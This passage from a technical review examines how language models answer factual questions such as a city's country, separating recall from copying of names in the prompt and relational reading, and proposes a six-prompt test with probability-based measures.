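Dahiya and Blondin also tried prompts of the form "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Peru is Lima. The capital of France is". Accuracy at choosing between the two capitals fell from 57% at step 512 to 8% at step 3000, then rose to 92% by the end of training. Each capital appears once, so repetition of the wrong answer can't explain the fall. Using the stated link and recalling a real capital would both favour "Paris". The most likely explanation is that the model favoured the most recent capital regardless of its country, which would be dummy copying. But the researchers did not run their tests of copying heads on these prompts. They showed only that a head which later lowers the wrong capital's score had almost no effect during the dip.

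Even a model that gives the wrong answer may be using part of the question. In another test of copying, *From Copying to Composition* (2026) found that the value requested in the question began to control the candidates' scores before the right answer scored highest. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) found that OLMo-2-7B began to represent questions by the order in which the prompt mentions people before it could use that order to find the stated fact. Relational reading may develop in stages. If so, a wrong answer shows only that the last stage is missing.

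Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the training data may determine the order. They trained tiny models on sequences of three symbols in which the right answer was usually the last symbol. In a few sequences, the last symbol repeated the first, and the right answer was the middle one. All ten models fell below chance on these exceptions at some point, so a common rule with rare exceptions can produce the dip. However, "copying" in this test means only predicting the last symbol, so the result doesn't show that Pythia's heads developed for the same reason.

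The researchers limit their full account to names in the three Pythia models. They found related changes in two GPT-2 models and OLMo-1B but did not establish that the same mechanism caused them. The public checkpoints around the dip are 1,000 steps apart, so it is hard to date the changes precisely.

### A late jump in exact copying

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, measured a more demanding kind of copying. They trained models with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens of text. Each test prompt contained 50 sequences of random tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of those sequences. The model had to reproduce the next six tokens of that sequence. This tests induction because the repeated 12 tokens provide a cue.

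The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and jumped at 15 billion. The researchers compare this to grokking, in which a model suddenly begins to succeed on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. They give two further reasons for the comparison:

- The jump depended on the number of training steps. Models trained with batches of different sizes all learned to copy after about 38,000 steps, although they had seen very different amounts of text. Earlier research had found that the amount of data does not affect the speed of grokking either.
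- Induction heads developed in shallow layers first and in deeper layers later. Earlier work had found that deeper circuits form after grokking.

Methods that encourage grokking also helped. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the attention during training, brought the jump forward to 10 billion tokens.

The comparison with grokking is suggestive, but the late jump may partly reflect the difficulty of the test. In ordinary grokking, the training and test examples come from the same task, whereas these models were trained on natural text and tested on copying random tokens. Lv and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They also report that a general measure of how well the models used earlier text had stabilised after only 1.85 billion training tokens, which they take as a sign that copying on the training data had already levelled off.

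Induction heads can form much earlier than 15 billion tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the step at which they appear:

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. Lv and colleagues trained their main model on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, for which the formula gives about 800 steps, or 0.4 billion tokens. This is only a rough estimate for a different training set-up, but it suggests that the first induction heads appeared long before the models could copy six tokens reliably.

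According to the formula, doubling the batch size should cut the number of training steps before copying appears by about 23%, whereas Lv and colleagues found almost no change. Aoyama and colleagues checked the formula on models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters and found that model size made no significant difference.

When a model "learns to copy" depends on the test. Pythia preferred a repeated name by about 4 billion training tokens, and this preference didn't require a repeated cue. Exact copying of a long random sequence appeared later in training, in a different model. Neither result shows when dummy copying with an unrelated country first appears.

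### Learning that two names go together

Training can also produce a shallow association in the weights, which is easy to confuse with copying. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented 20 countries, each with a capital famous for an animal. For example, Copperton, the capital of Andoria, is famous for its lion. No model could have learned these facts beforehand.

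The researchers trained existing models further on one of two kinds of text. Narrative text contained direct statements of each fact in ten wordings. Referencing text included the right city alongside others and linked it to the country indirectly. For example, a passage might give four cities a colour each, then refer to the capital of Andoria as coloured green. Predicting "green" requires recalling which city is the capital and finding that city's colour in the passage. Picking one of the passage's colours at random would succeed only a quarter of the time.

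They measured what the models had learned with two ratios:

comparison ratio = P(Copperton | the capital city of Andoria is) / P(another city | the capital city of Andoria is)

negation ratio = P(Copperton | the capital city of Andoria is) / P(Copperton | the capital city of Andoria is not)

After training on narrative text, the models had a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1. They had learned to associate Copperton with Andoria and "capital", but predicted Copperton almost as strongly after "is not" as after "is". Models often mishandle negation even for facts they have learned, but the same models had a clearly higher negation ratio after training on referencing text.

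The table shows how accurately LLaMA 3 8B then answered questions.

| Question | Narrative text | Referencing text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, such as which animal Copperton is famous for | 100% | 100% |
| Reversed, such as which city is famous for its lion | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparing two cities' animals, such as which runs faster | 65% | 84% |
| Combining two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for | 38.8% | 92.5% |

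The model's ability to use the facts therefore varied widely even when it scored perfectly on direct questions. The problem persisted in a 70-billion-parameter model, which answered only 35% of the combined questions correctly after training on narrative text. The researchers also tested multiple-choice questions, but some of the referencing text had that format, and they warn that training on multiple-choice text makes the score meaningless.

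Zhang and colleagues found that the two kinds of learning also depended on different layers by undoing the changes that training had made to selected layers. Direct answers learned from narrative text depended mainly on the middle layers, while the more usable knowledge depended on the lowest third. Resetting the upper two-thirds of the layers and training again on the same text raised LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy on combined questions from 38.8% to 51.2%.

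A direct question about Andoria's capital does not contain "Copperton", so a model that answers it correctly gets the answer from its weights rather than from the prompt. This counts as recall even if the model has learned little more than that the names go together. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar error with real places, in which models call Toronto the capital of Canada because the two names often occur together in training text. If the prompt doesn't mention Toronto, this is also recall of an association, though a misleading one.

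These experiments used 40 facts and models that had already finished their initial training. Zhang and colleagues leave open how the two kinds of learning develop when a model is trained from scratch.

### Large and fully trained models

The detailed evidence on copying heads covers models only up to 1 billion parameters. Dahiya and Blondin found that accuracy at step 2000 also fell below chance in larger models, to 32% in Pythia-6.9B and 42% in Pythia-12B. Replacing the model's internal state at the second "John" improved the margin in both, but this doesn't show that copying heads caused the errors.

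The dip also ends early in training, so it can't by itself explain a finished model's errors. The recovery doesn't show that suppression will always be strong enough. None of the three main studies tracked a model's recall of a city's country while also measuring how much an unrelated country gained from being in the prompt. That comparison matters most for rarely mentioned cities. If a model has not learned that Lyon is in France, lowering the score for "Peru" won't give it the right answer.

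Researchers could also change how copying develops and see whether suppression still appears, as Dahiya and Blondin propose. One possible method comes from *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), which reports training models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters on text arranged so that induction could not predict the right next token. Testing such models on prompts that mention a country would show whether dummy copying develops even when training discourages induction.

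## A test for one city and one country

A researcher can combine the designs from the earlier experiments to test how one model answers one question, in this case which country Lyon is in. This combined test has not been validated. The earlier studies tried its parts separately, on different models and questions, so anyone using it should first run it on cities whose countries the model clearly does or doesn't know.

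The test has six prompts:

| Number | Prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | Lyon is in the country of |
| 2 | My neighbour likes films from Peru. Lyon is in the country of |
| 3 | My neighbour likes films from France. Lyon is in the country of |
| 4 | Lyon is a city in Peru. Lyon is in the country of |
| 5 | Ostrel is a city in Kenya. Pimbera is a city in Chile. Pimbera is in the country of |
| 6 | My neighbour likes films from Peru. Pimbera is in the country of |

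Ostrel and Pimbera are invented names, so the weights should hold no facts about them. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, recommend such names because a text that contradicts a stored fact can cause a wrong answer even when the model has understood the text. They tested 50 simple questions with texts that were true, false or about invented entities. GPT-3.5 scored almost perfectly with the true texts and those about invented entities, but below 70% with the false ones.

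### What each route predicts

"None" in this table means that the route supplies no answer.

| Prompt | Recall | Relational reading | Dummy copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question alone | France | None | None |
| 2. Films from Peru | France | None | Peru |
| 3. Films from France | France | None | France |
| 4. Lyon placed in Peru | France | Peru | Peru |
| 5. Two invented cities | None | The country stated for Pimbera | Kenya or Chile, whichever city the question names |
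| 6. Invented city, films from Peru | None | None | Peru |

The model will write something even when no route supplies an answer, so the researcher also needs to test the bare prompt "Pimbera is in the country of", in case the name alone leads the model to guess Peru.

Prompt 3 can show how much mentioning the country raises the log-probability of the right answer, but it can't separate recall from dummy copying. The prompt works best with a city whose country the model gets right only some of the time. If the model already gives "France" a probability of 80%, the log-probability can rise by at most 0.22, however strong the copying is.

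Prompt 5 needs four versions, covering both sentence orders and both pairings of cities with countries, to catch shortcuts such as always naming the last country. A model that names the next country after "Pimbera" would still get all four right, so the researcher should repeat them in the form "Chile is home to Pimbera. Kenya is home to Ostrel." In this example, the next country after "Pimbera" is Kenya, which is wrong.

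### Measuring the two effects

Let P₁, P₂ and P₄ be the model's probabilities after prompts 1, 2 and 4. Then

copying effect = log P₂(Peru) − log P₁(Peru)

relation effect = log P₄(Peru) − log P₂(Peru)

The copying effect is the quantity that Liu and Chu use for contextual entrainment, applied here to an unrelated sentence. The relation effect is the further change when the prompt places Lyon in Peru. These made-up probabilities show how the calculation works:

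| Prompt | France | Peru | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question alone | 80% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2. Films from Peru | 74% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 4. Lyon placed in Peru | 30% | 60% | 0.3% |

Mentioning Peru makes the answer "Peru" ten times as probable, a copying effect of 2.30 in natural logarithms. The false statement makes it another thirty times as probable, a relation effect of 3.40. This imaginary model copies to some extent, but it answers "France" after the sentence about films and "Peru" only when the prompt places Lyon in Peru.

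The table includes Kenya because the probability of "Peru" can rise without any copying. Suppose the extra sentence lowered the logit of "France" by 2 and changed nothing else. "Peru" would rise from 0.2% to 0.65%, an apparent copying effect of 1.18, only because "France" had become less likely. "Kenya" would rise by the same factor, so subtracting its change removes the error. In the made-up example, the log-probability of "Kenya" rises by 0.41 between prompts 1 and 2, which leaves a corrected copying effect of 1.90. The corrected effect is the change in ℓ(Peru) − ℓ(Kenya), which doesn't depend on the logits of other words.

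The probabilities themselves also matter, because the same amount of copying can have very different results. Suppose a mention raises the logit of "Peru" by 2.30 and changes no other logit. If "Peru" starts at 0.2%, it rises to about 2%. For an obscure city, the model might give the right country 15% and "Peru" 5%. The same mention would raise "Peru" to 34% and lower the right country to 10%. The uncorrected copying effect is slightly smaller in the second case (1.93, compared with 2.28), even though the mention changes the answer only in that case.

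Liu and Chu ran a similar comparison on 16 kinds of fact. For example, they asked models which country Tokyo is in. The question appeared alone, after a true statement about Paris, or after a false statement that Tokyo is in France. The table shows how often each model's written answer was right.

| Model | No added text | True, about another entity | False, about the queried entity |
|---|---|---|---|
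| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79% | 45% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79% | 73% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67% | 54% | 38% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 81% | 81% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57% | 8% | 29% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 81% | 74% | 69% |

Five of the six models were less accurate after the false statement about the queried entity than after the true statement, as expected from a relation effect. The exception was the base version of Gemma, which did much worse after the true statement. These figures can't be used to measure copying and relation effects separately, because accuracy doesn't show which wrong answer a model gave and the statement about Paris is also a parallel example.

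### Controls for the added sentence

Prompts 2 and 4 differ in more than the stated link. Prompt 4 mentions Lyon twice, and its first sentence is a false statement about geography. Two more sentences help separate these differences. "Kyoto is a city in Peru" is also a false statement about geography, but it doesn't mention Lyon. "Lyon has a festival of films from Peru" mentions both names without placing Lyon in Peru. If either sentence raises "Peru" as much as prompt 4 does, the relation effect does not depend on the stated location.

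The researcher should repeat the test with perhaps 20 countries in place of Peru, because one country may be unusually easy or hard to copy. Belgium is a more plausible mistake for a French city than Peru. The researcher should also use several wordings of the sentences and the question, since a change of wording alone moved one model's preference for the right capital by 95 percentage points in the experiments with false statements. An average over countries and wordings is better evidence about Lyon than any single prompt, and the spread of results indicates how reliable that average is.

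The added sentences should have the same length and put the country in the same place, much as Farahani and colleagues kept their paired sentences to 12 to 16 words. Otherwise a difference between prompts 2 and 4 could come from the distance between "Peru" and the question. Tao and colleagues found that models used less information from later parts of a text, even with the sentences shuffled. Their texts had up to 50 sentences, so the effect may be much weaker here. Prompt 4 uses "Lyon is a city in Peru" because it has six words, like the sentence about films. It also repeats less of the question than "Lyon is in Peru" would, which reduces the opportunity for induction. Sentences with the same number of words can still have different numbers of tokens, so the researcher should check the token counts for each model.

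A word that isn't a country can show whether the question strengthens copying of country names in particular. In "My neighbour likes films from Pixar", "Pixar" is in the same position as "Peru" but can't answer the question. If "Pixar" gains as much as "Peru", the model is probably repeating words regardless of their type. The sentence about Machu Picchu suggested earlier tests whether the topic alone is enough.

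### Invented cities and the option to decline

Prompt 6 has no correct country, but its unfinished sentence calls for one, so "Peru" may be a forced guess. A version for instruction-tuned models should tell the model to answer "unknown" if it can't tell. Basmov and colleagues gave a similar instruction, using 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions to choose the wording for each model.

The same instruction should accompany prompt 5, because a model that always declines would otherwise seem to pass prompt 6. The instruction should not tell the model to use only the text, since that would discourage recall if the researcher also used it for Lyon. Even when "unknown" is available, a model may answer "Peru" for reasons other than dummy copying. Basmov and colleagues found that models often gave an answer when the text described only a hypothetical situation, such as what would follow if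 an invented dish were a stew. A model that makes this mistake has used the link in the text but treated it as fact.

Invented names need to be checked against the training data too. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* compares real entities with invented ones, excluding any invented name that appeared in the training data. In Pythia-6.9b, added text changed answers about familiar entities significantly less than answers about invented ones for 73 of 122 open questions. The other 49 questions showed no such difference, so a model won't necessarily copy more when the city is invented.

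### Scoring the whole answer

Some country names consist of several tokens, and scoring only the first can confuse two countries. If the right answer is South Korea and the prompt mentions South Africa, a rise in "South" could favour either. The probability of a whole name a, made up of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, is

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × …

For example, if "South" has a probability of 30%, and after it "Korea" has 90% and "Africa" 5%, then "South Korea" has a probability of 27% and "South Africa" 1.5%.

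*Inside-Out* (2025) gives this formula and a version adjusted for length, which takes the nth root of the probability for a name of n tokens. The root makes long and short answers easier to compare, but it divides the copying effect by n. If a mention of South Korea makes "South" ten times as probable and leaves the probability of "Korea" after it unchanged, the effect is 2.30 for the full name but 1.15 after the adjustment. The unadjusted probability is therefore better for comparing copying effects between countries.

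Another problem is that instruction-tuned models often don't begin with the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) notes that a model may start with words such as "I believe", or with a token that looks like an answer but has another purpose. For example, an assistant might write, "Peru is where your neighbour's films come from, but Lyon is in France." A test that read only the first token would wrongly record the answer as Peru, and so would a program that searched the response for "Peru".

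*My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token scores heavily misrepresent the written answers of instruction-tuned models to multiple-choice questions, and questions whether probabilities for complete candidate answers are reliable. The test should therefore record first-token scores, full-name probabilities and written answers. *Memory vs. Context?*, the 2026 replication of the test with false capitals, found that full-name probabilities and written answers gave very similar estimates of how often models preferred the right answer (correlation 0.98). For the false answer the correlation was only 0.73, mainly because models sometimes wrote a third answer, so the choice of scoring method may matter more for copying than for recall.

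### What the answers cannot settle

The two effects may not be additive when a model uses several routes at once. For instance, stating a link between Lyon and Peru might make a copying head attend more to "Peru". The relation effect would then include extra copying, and comparing answers could not separate that copying from relational reading.

Suppose a model answers prompt 1 correctly but says "Peru" after the sentence about films. It evidently has some stored association between Lyon and France, but it doesn't answer "France" when the prompt includes a distraction. The comparison with Kenya helps to show whether the score for "Peru" rose, the score for "France" fell, or both. It doesn't show whether the model failed to look up the fact about Lyon or looked it up and failed to carry it to the end of the prompt.

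A wrong answer to prompt 1 doesn't prove that the fact is missing either. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model has encoded from facts it can state directly. When models designed for reasoning, such as GPT-5, could write out their thinking, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't state directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) offers two explanations for such gains: writing more tokens gives the model more computation, whatever the tokens mean, and writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve.

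Written reasoning also changes what the test measures. A model might write that Lyon is on the Rhône, in France, before it answers. Its own text then links Lyon to France, so the final step can be relational reading even though the fact came from recall. A probability measured just before the final answer would miss the earlier recall. The researcher should run the prompts with reasoning switched off, as Liu and Chu did for Qwen3, and again with it on, keeping the reasoning text. The results may differ considerably. Tao and colleagues found that about 55% of the statements in two reasoning models' English answers followed from the prompt, compared with 70% to 75% for most of the other models.

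If a company's service doesn't provide probabilities, the researcher can run each prompt many times and count the answers, but this is much less sensitive. A rise from 0.2% to 2% would mean about one "Peru" in 500 answers before the mention and ten in 500 after it.

### When to examine activations

The answers and probabilities are enough to show whether an unrelated mention changes what a model writes. The researcher needs activations to learn how much the mention in prompt 3 contributed to a correct "France", why recall failed under distraction, or whether copying and relational reading use the same heads.

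One approach is to switch off heads that raise the scores of words in the prompt and run prompts 1 to 4 again. Niu and colleagues found a different set of such heads for each relation, which suggests that cities and countries need their own search. Liu and Chu also searched separately for each of 16 relations, then picked out the heads that at least half of the searches had selected. These shared heads made up 2% to 4% of the total. Across six models, switching them off reduced a repeated sentence's average gain in log-probability per token from 2.02 to 1.11. Switching off the heads chosen for each relation reduced it to 0.05, but also lowered accuracy on questions without added text by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the shared heads.

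If switching off the shared heads shrinks the copying effect but leaves the relation effect largely intact, the two effects probably depend on partly different heads. If both shrink, the same heads may produce both effects, or switching them off may have damaged the model more generally. Prompt 1 tests for damage to recall, and prompt 5 tests for damage to relational reading. Liu and Chu found that switching off an equal number of random heads lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on questions without added text, so the researcher should also run the same six prompts with random heads switched off.

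## What a right answer shows about what the model knows

The six-prompt test needs many runs for a single city, whereas most evaluations run each question once and count the right answers. That count reflects stored facts more accurately when a model without the facts would rarely answer correctly.

The likelihood ratio measures this:

ratio = P(right answer | the model knows the fact) / P(right answer | it does not)

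Here "knows" means that the weights store the fact and the model can usually recall it. Multiplying the odds that the model knows the fact before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a right answer. The table uses made-up rates for Lyon and starts from even odds.

| Prompt | Right if the model knows | Right if it does not | Ratio | Probability that it knows, after a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
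| Bare | 98% | 2% | 49 | 98% |
| Mentions France | 98% | 70% | 1.4 | 58% |
| Mentions Peru | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99% |

On the bare prompt, a model that doesn't know the fact has to guess among many countries, so a right answer is strong evidence that the model knows it. If the prompt mentions France, a model that doesn't know the fact can still answer correctly by copying, so a right answer raises the probability that the model knows it only from 50% to 58%. If the prompt mentions Peru, a model that doesn't know the fact is less likely to answer "France" by luck, so a right answer is slightly better evidence than on the bare prompt.

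How much a right answer shows also depends on how likely it was, before seeing the answer, that the model knew the city's country. For a famous city where that probability starts at 90%, a right answer raises it to 99.8% on the bare prompt and 93% when the prompt mentions France. For an obscure city where it starts at 10%, a right answer raises it to 84% on the bare prompt and 13% when the prompt mentions France.

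Across a whole test set, a model that knows half the facts would score 50% on bare prompts and 84% if every prompt mentioned the right country. A researcher who knew the 70% guess rate exactly could calculate from the 84% score that the model knows half the facts, but one who estimated the guess rate at 75% would get 39%. For bare prompts, overestimating the guess rate by five points would lower the result only to 47%.

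Repeating the question doesn't help much, because a model that copies "France" from one prompt will probably copy it from the next. If the answers were independent, about 12 right answers with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 each would be as informative as one with a ratio of 49. A wrong answer is more informative than a right one when the prompt mentions France. A model that knows the fact errs 2% of the time and one that doesn't errs 30% of the time, so a single error lowers the probability that the model knows the fact from 50% to 6%.

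### Guesses from names and wording

The 2% guess rate holds only if nothing in the bare prompt points to France, but a French-sounding city name could. If a model that didn't know the fact answered "France" 40% of the time because of the name, the ratio would fall from 49 to about 2.5, even with no country in the prompt.

This problem affected early claims about stored knowledge. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) reported that BERT held relational knowledge comparable to that in a database extracted automatically from text. In its benchmark, LAMA, a model fills in the missing word in sentences such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ___."

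Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, found that BERT often answered based on how a name sounded. It correctly gave French as the language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, who were also French-speaking actors.

They then removed questions in which the subject's name hinted at the answer. One filter dropped a question if the name contained the answer, as "Apple Watch" contains "Apple". It removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. Another filter prompted BERT for the language, city or country in which each part of a person's name was common, and dropped the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three predictions. The smaller version of BERT scored 29.2% on all the questions, 22.3% after the first filter and 20.2% after both.

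Poerner and colleagues tested a modified BERT in which they replaced each subject's name with a vector derived from Wikipedia's text and links, which hid the spelling from the model. This version's score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2% when only the remaining questions were counted, which makes it less likely that those questions were simply harder.

The wording of a question can also favour certain answers. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a second set of questions in which every possible answer was equally common. On average, the five most common right answers for a relation covered 48% of the questions in LAMA but only 8% in the new set. The larger version of BERT gave its five most frequent answers to 58% of the questions in LAMA and still gave its top five to 52% in the new set. Its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

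BERT also gave similar answers when the researchers hid the subject, as in "___ was born in ___". It therefore scored well with some prompts that were about a different fact from the one being tested. For example, BERT named the right place of work 11% of the time after "used to work in" and 40% of the time after "was born in". Similarly, a model that tends to answer "France" whatever the city would score well on a test with too many French cities.

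### Sorting recall from heuristics and guesses

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed a method called PRISM to separate such answers before studying how a model produces them. It builds a different set of prompts for each model, because models differ in what they have stored and which shortcuts they use. These are the four categories, with examples from GPT-2 XL:

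| Category | How the researchers selected it | Example and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | Well-known real subject, right and confident answer, no sign of a shortcut | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore |
| Heuristics recall | Invented subject, confident answer, sign of one shortcut | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": Ukraine |
| Guesswork | Little-known real subject, answer of the right type but not confident | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": Russia |
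| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentence cut off before an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in the": singles |

The researchers counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the same question, and as a guess if it was in the top three for only one. They used the number of views of a subject's Wikipedia page to judge whether the model was likely to have memorised facts about that subject.

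They also checked for three shortcuts:

- Overlap with the subject, as when GPT-2 XL answered that Olre Hellspirit was originally from "Hell".
- The person's name, if the answer was among the model's top ten when it completed a sentence about where that name is common.
- The wording, if the answer was among the top ten after the researchers replaced the subject with a general word such as "he", "she" or "it".

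Saynova and colleagues then used causal tracing. For each activation they restored, they measured how much of the probability lost by garbling the subject came back:

normalised effect = (P_restored − P_garbled) / |P_original − P_garbled|

If garbling lowers the probability of an answer from 60% to 10%, and restoring one activation raises it to 35%, the effect is 0.5, because the restoration recovers half of the lost probability. Another experiment blocked attention from the last position to the subject, and the results for GPT-2 XL differed by category.

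| Category | Activations with the largest effect in causal tracing | Fall in the answer's probability with attention to the subject blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | Middle MLP layers at the subject's last token | 80% |
| Heuristics recall | No position stood out | Almost none |
| Guesswork | Late layers at the last position | 40% |
| Generic language modelling | Late layers at the last position | 7% |

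Causal tracing in two Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions. The result for exact fact recall fits the account in which MLP layers retrieve facts at the subject. The result for heuristics is harder to explain, because an answer based on a person's name should depend on the subject, but blocking attention to the subject only slightly reduced the probability of such answers. Saynova and colleagues say this needs further analysis.

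The recall examples concern well-known subjects and include only right answers, whereas the heuristics examples concern invented subjects, for which no answer is right. Some of the contrast between the categories could therefore come from how familiar the names are, rather than from how the model reaches its answer.

Mixing the categories can hide these differences. When the researchers combined exact recall, heuristics and guesswork examples in roughly equal numbers, causal tracing again pointed to the middle MLP layers. An average over right answers can therefore look like recall even when the model produced many of them in other ways.

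This could affect the original evidence for that account. Meng and colleagues based it on 1,209 statements from a dataset called CounterFact that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues found signs of a shortcut in 510 of them. Only about 478 had no such signs and were about subjects popular enough that the model had probably memorised the fact. Eight of the statements contained "not", so "French" counted as right after a sentence about what Louis Bonaparte's language is not. But these signs show only that a shortcut was available. GPT-2 XL may have stored the fact that Apple created MacApp even if it could also guess "Apple" from the wording of the prompt.

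Activations can provide some evidence, which a right answer alone lacks, of whether the model used recall. Saynova and colleagues trained a small network to predict each example's category from the causal-tracing results. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For GPT-2 XL, it labelled 72% of the recall examples as recall, but also 11% of the heuristics examples, so the label "recall" has a likelihood ratio of about 6.4 for recall over heuristics. This may be optimistic, because the 1,322 recall prompts for this model cover only 191 facts, and prompts about the same fact may have appeared in both training and testing.

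PRISM has no category for dummy copying, because its prompts don't mention a candidate answer separately from the subject. The closest case is the overlap between "Hellspirit" and "Hell". PRISM's filters detected no shortcut in 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident answers about invented subjects. Of these, 938 were about what an invented town was the capital of. Saynova and colleagues suspect that the towns' names suggested particular countries. Their filter for people's names could not detect this. Giving the same country for several wordings of a prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the answer.

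### Wrong answers about facts the model has stored

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* measured how often models fail to recall facts they have stored, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not directly recall 26% to 34%. (The paper's introduction gives 25% to 33%.) Even when they could write out their thinking, they could not recall 11% to 12%.

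This makes a wrong answer weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact. Suppose a model that has stored Lyon's country recalls it only 70% of the time, and a model that has not stored it guesses right 2% of the time. Starting from even odds, a wrong answer on the bare prompt leaves a 23% chance that the fact is in the weights. With the earlier recall rate of 98%, that chance would have been 2%.

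The researchers tested encoding by giving a model the text of a Wikipedia passage up to the answer, typically about 100 words. The model had to complete the sentence or answer a question about the missing fact. Such a passage could give the answer away, so the researchers took several precautions:

- The text never contained the answer.
- They asked a language model to select answers that a reader could not guess from the passage, and to reject passages with more than one possible answer.
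- They switched off thinking, to make it harder for a model to work out the answer from other facts.

These precautions rule out copying the answer from the passage, but not inferring it. Choosing answers that seem hard to guess also doesn't measure how often a model without the fact would guess them. A useful control would be to give the models similar passages about invented subjects and see how often they confidently produced the expected kind of answer.

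The results for small models suggest that the passages did not make the answers obvious. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. But larger models may also be better at guessing from a passage, so these results don't show how much guessing contributed to the 95% to 98%.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall also comes from the definitions. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded at either of two tasks. It counted as known only if the model passed all four questions, two in each direction. The model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task or question, independently of the others. It would encode 99% of facts but know only 66%, even though it did equally well with and without the passages. Real results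 for the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but the size of the gap still depends on how the researchers defined "encoded" and "known".

The comparison between common and rare facts is stronger evidence because it applies the same standard to both. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed pages and 94.5% from the least viewed. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 85% from the most viewed pages but only 63% from the least viewed. When a model of this kind gives a wrong answer about an obscure city, it may well have encoded the fact but failed to recall it. Page views, which PRISM used for GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, are therefore a poor guide to whether a newer model has encoded a fact.

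Reversed questions show a similar gap. GPT-5 correctly answered 83% of direct questions about encoded facts and 74% of reversed ones. When the questions came with four options, no model did clearly worse on the reversed ones. Repeating a word from the prompt would not favour the right answer, because the prompt also contains three wrong ones. But recognising an answer is easier than producing it, and blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time.

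### Answers in worked examples and documents

Evaluators often put worked examples before a question to show a model what kind of answer they want. If the examples before a question about which country Lyon is in include "Nice is in France", they also supply the answer. Cao and colleagues avoided this by choosing ten examples for each question, none of which had the same answer as the question.

These examples raised BERT's accuracy from 30.4% to 36.2%, mainly by helping it give the right type of answer. Among candidates of the right type, the correct one rose in BERT's ranking in 33% of cases, kept its place in 35% and fell in 31%. The examples therefore hardly helped BERT choose between candidates of the same type, such as one country over another.

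Examples that leave out the right country can still bias the answer, because contextual entrainment can raise the scores of the wrong countries they mention. An evaluator could compare these results with those from a prompt that replaces the examples with the instruction "Answer with the name of a country", which specifies the type of answer without naming any candidate.

Retrieved documents cause a larger problem. Cao and colleagues added the first paragraph of a retrieved document to the prompt for each question. Accuracy rose from 35% to 64% when the paragraph contained the answer and fell from 25% to 23% when it did not.

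The paragraphs still helped when the answer was masked, with accuracy over all questions at 35.7%, compared with 30.4% without documents. The researchers divided the questions by whether BERT could fill in the masked answer from the rest of the paragraph. Documents raised accuracy by 21 points when it could and by 7 points when it could not. The researchers call the first case implicit leakage. For example, a paragraph that places Lyon south-east of Paris makes "France" easy to infer.

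However, BERT may have filled in some of the masked answers by recalling them. Without any document, it answered 40% of the questions in the first group correctly, compared with 29% in the second. A document can supply a fact or help the model recall it, so a gain from documents doesn't prove that the model lacked the fact.

### Search agents that already have the answer

A model can also give a right answer from memory that looks as if it came from reading. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this with search agents, which are models that search the web and open pages over many steps. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, an existing benchmark of hard questions for such agents, in at least one of four attempts. With tools, it reached 73%.

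The researchers also let six models search a fixed library after removing every document that supported the right answer. Under the same four-attempt rule, the models averaged 6%, compared with 26% when they could not search. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses.

However, if the agents had relied only on memory, removing the documents would have left their scores near 26%. They must have given up many answers that they could produce without searching, much as the models in MemToC dropped right answers when a tool contradicted them. Some of the remaining documents were chosen to mislead, and checking how often the wrong answers came from those documents would show whether copying contributed.

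The searches are more direct evidence that the agents relied on memory. More than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the agent's own reasoning rather than in a search result. When an agent retrieved a supporting document, it used the evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

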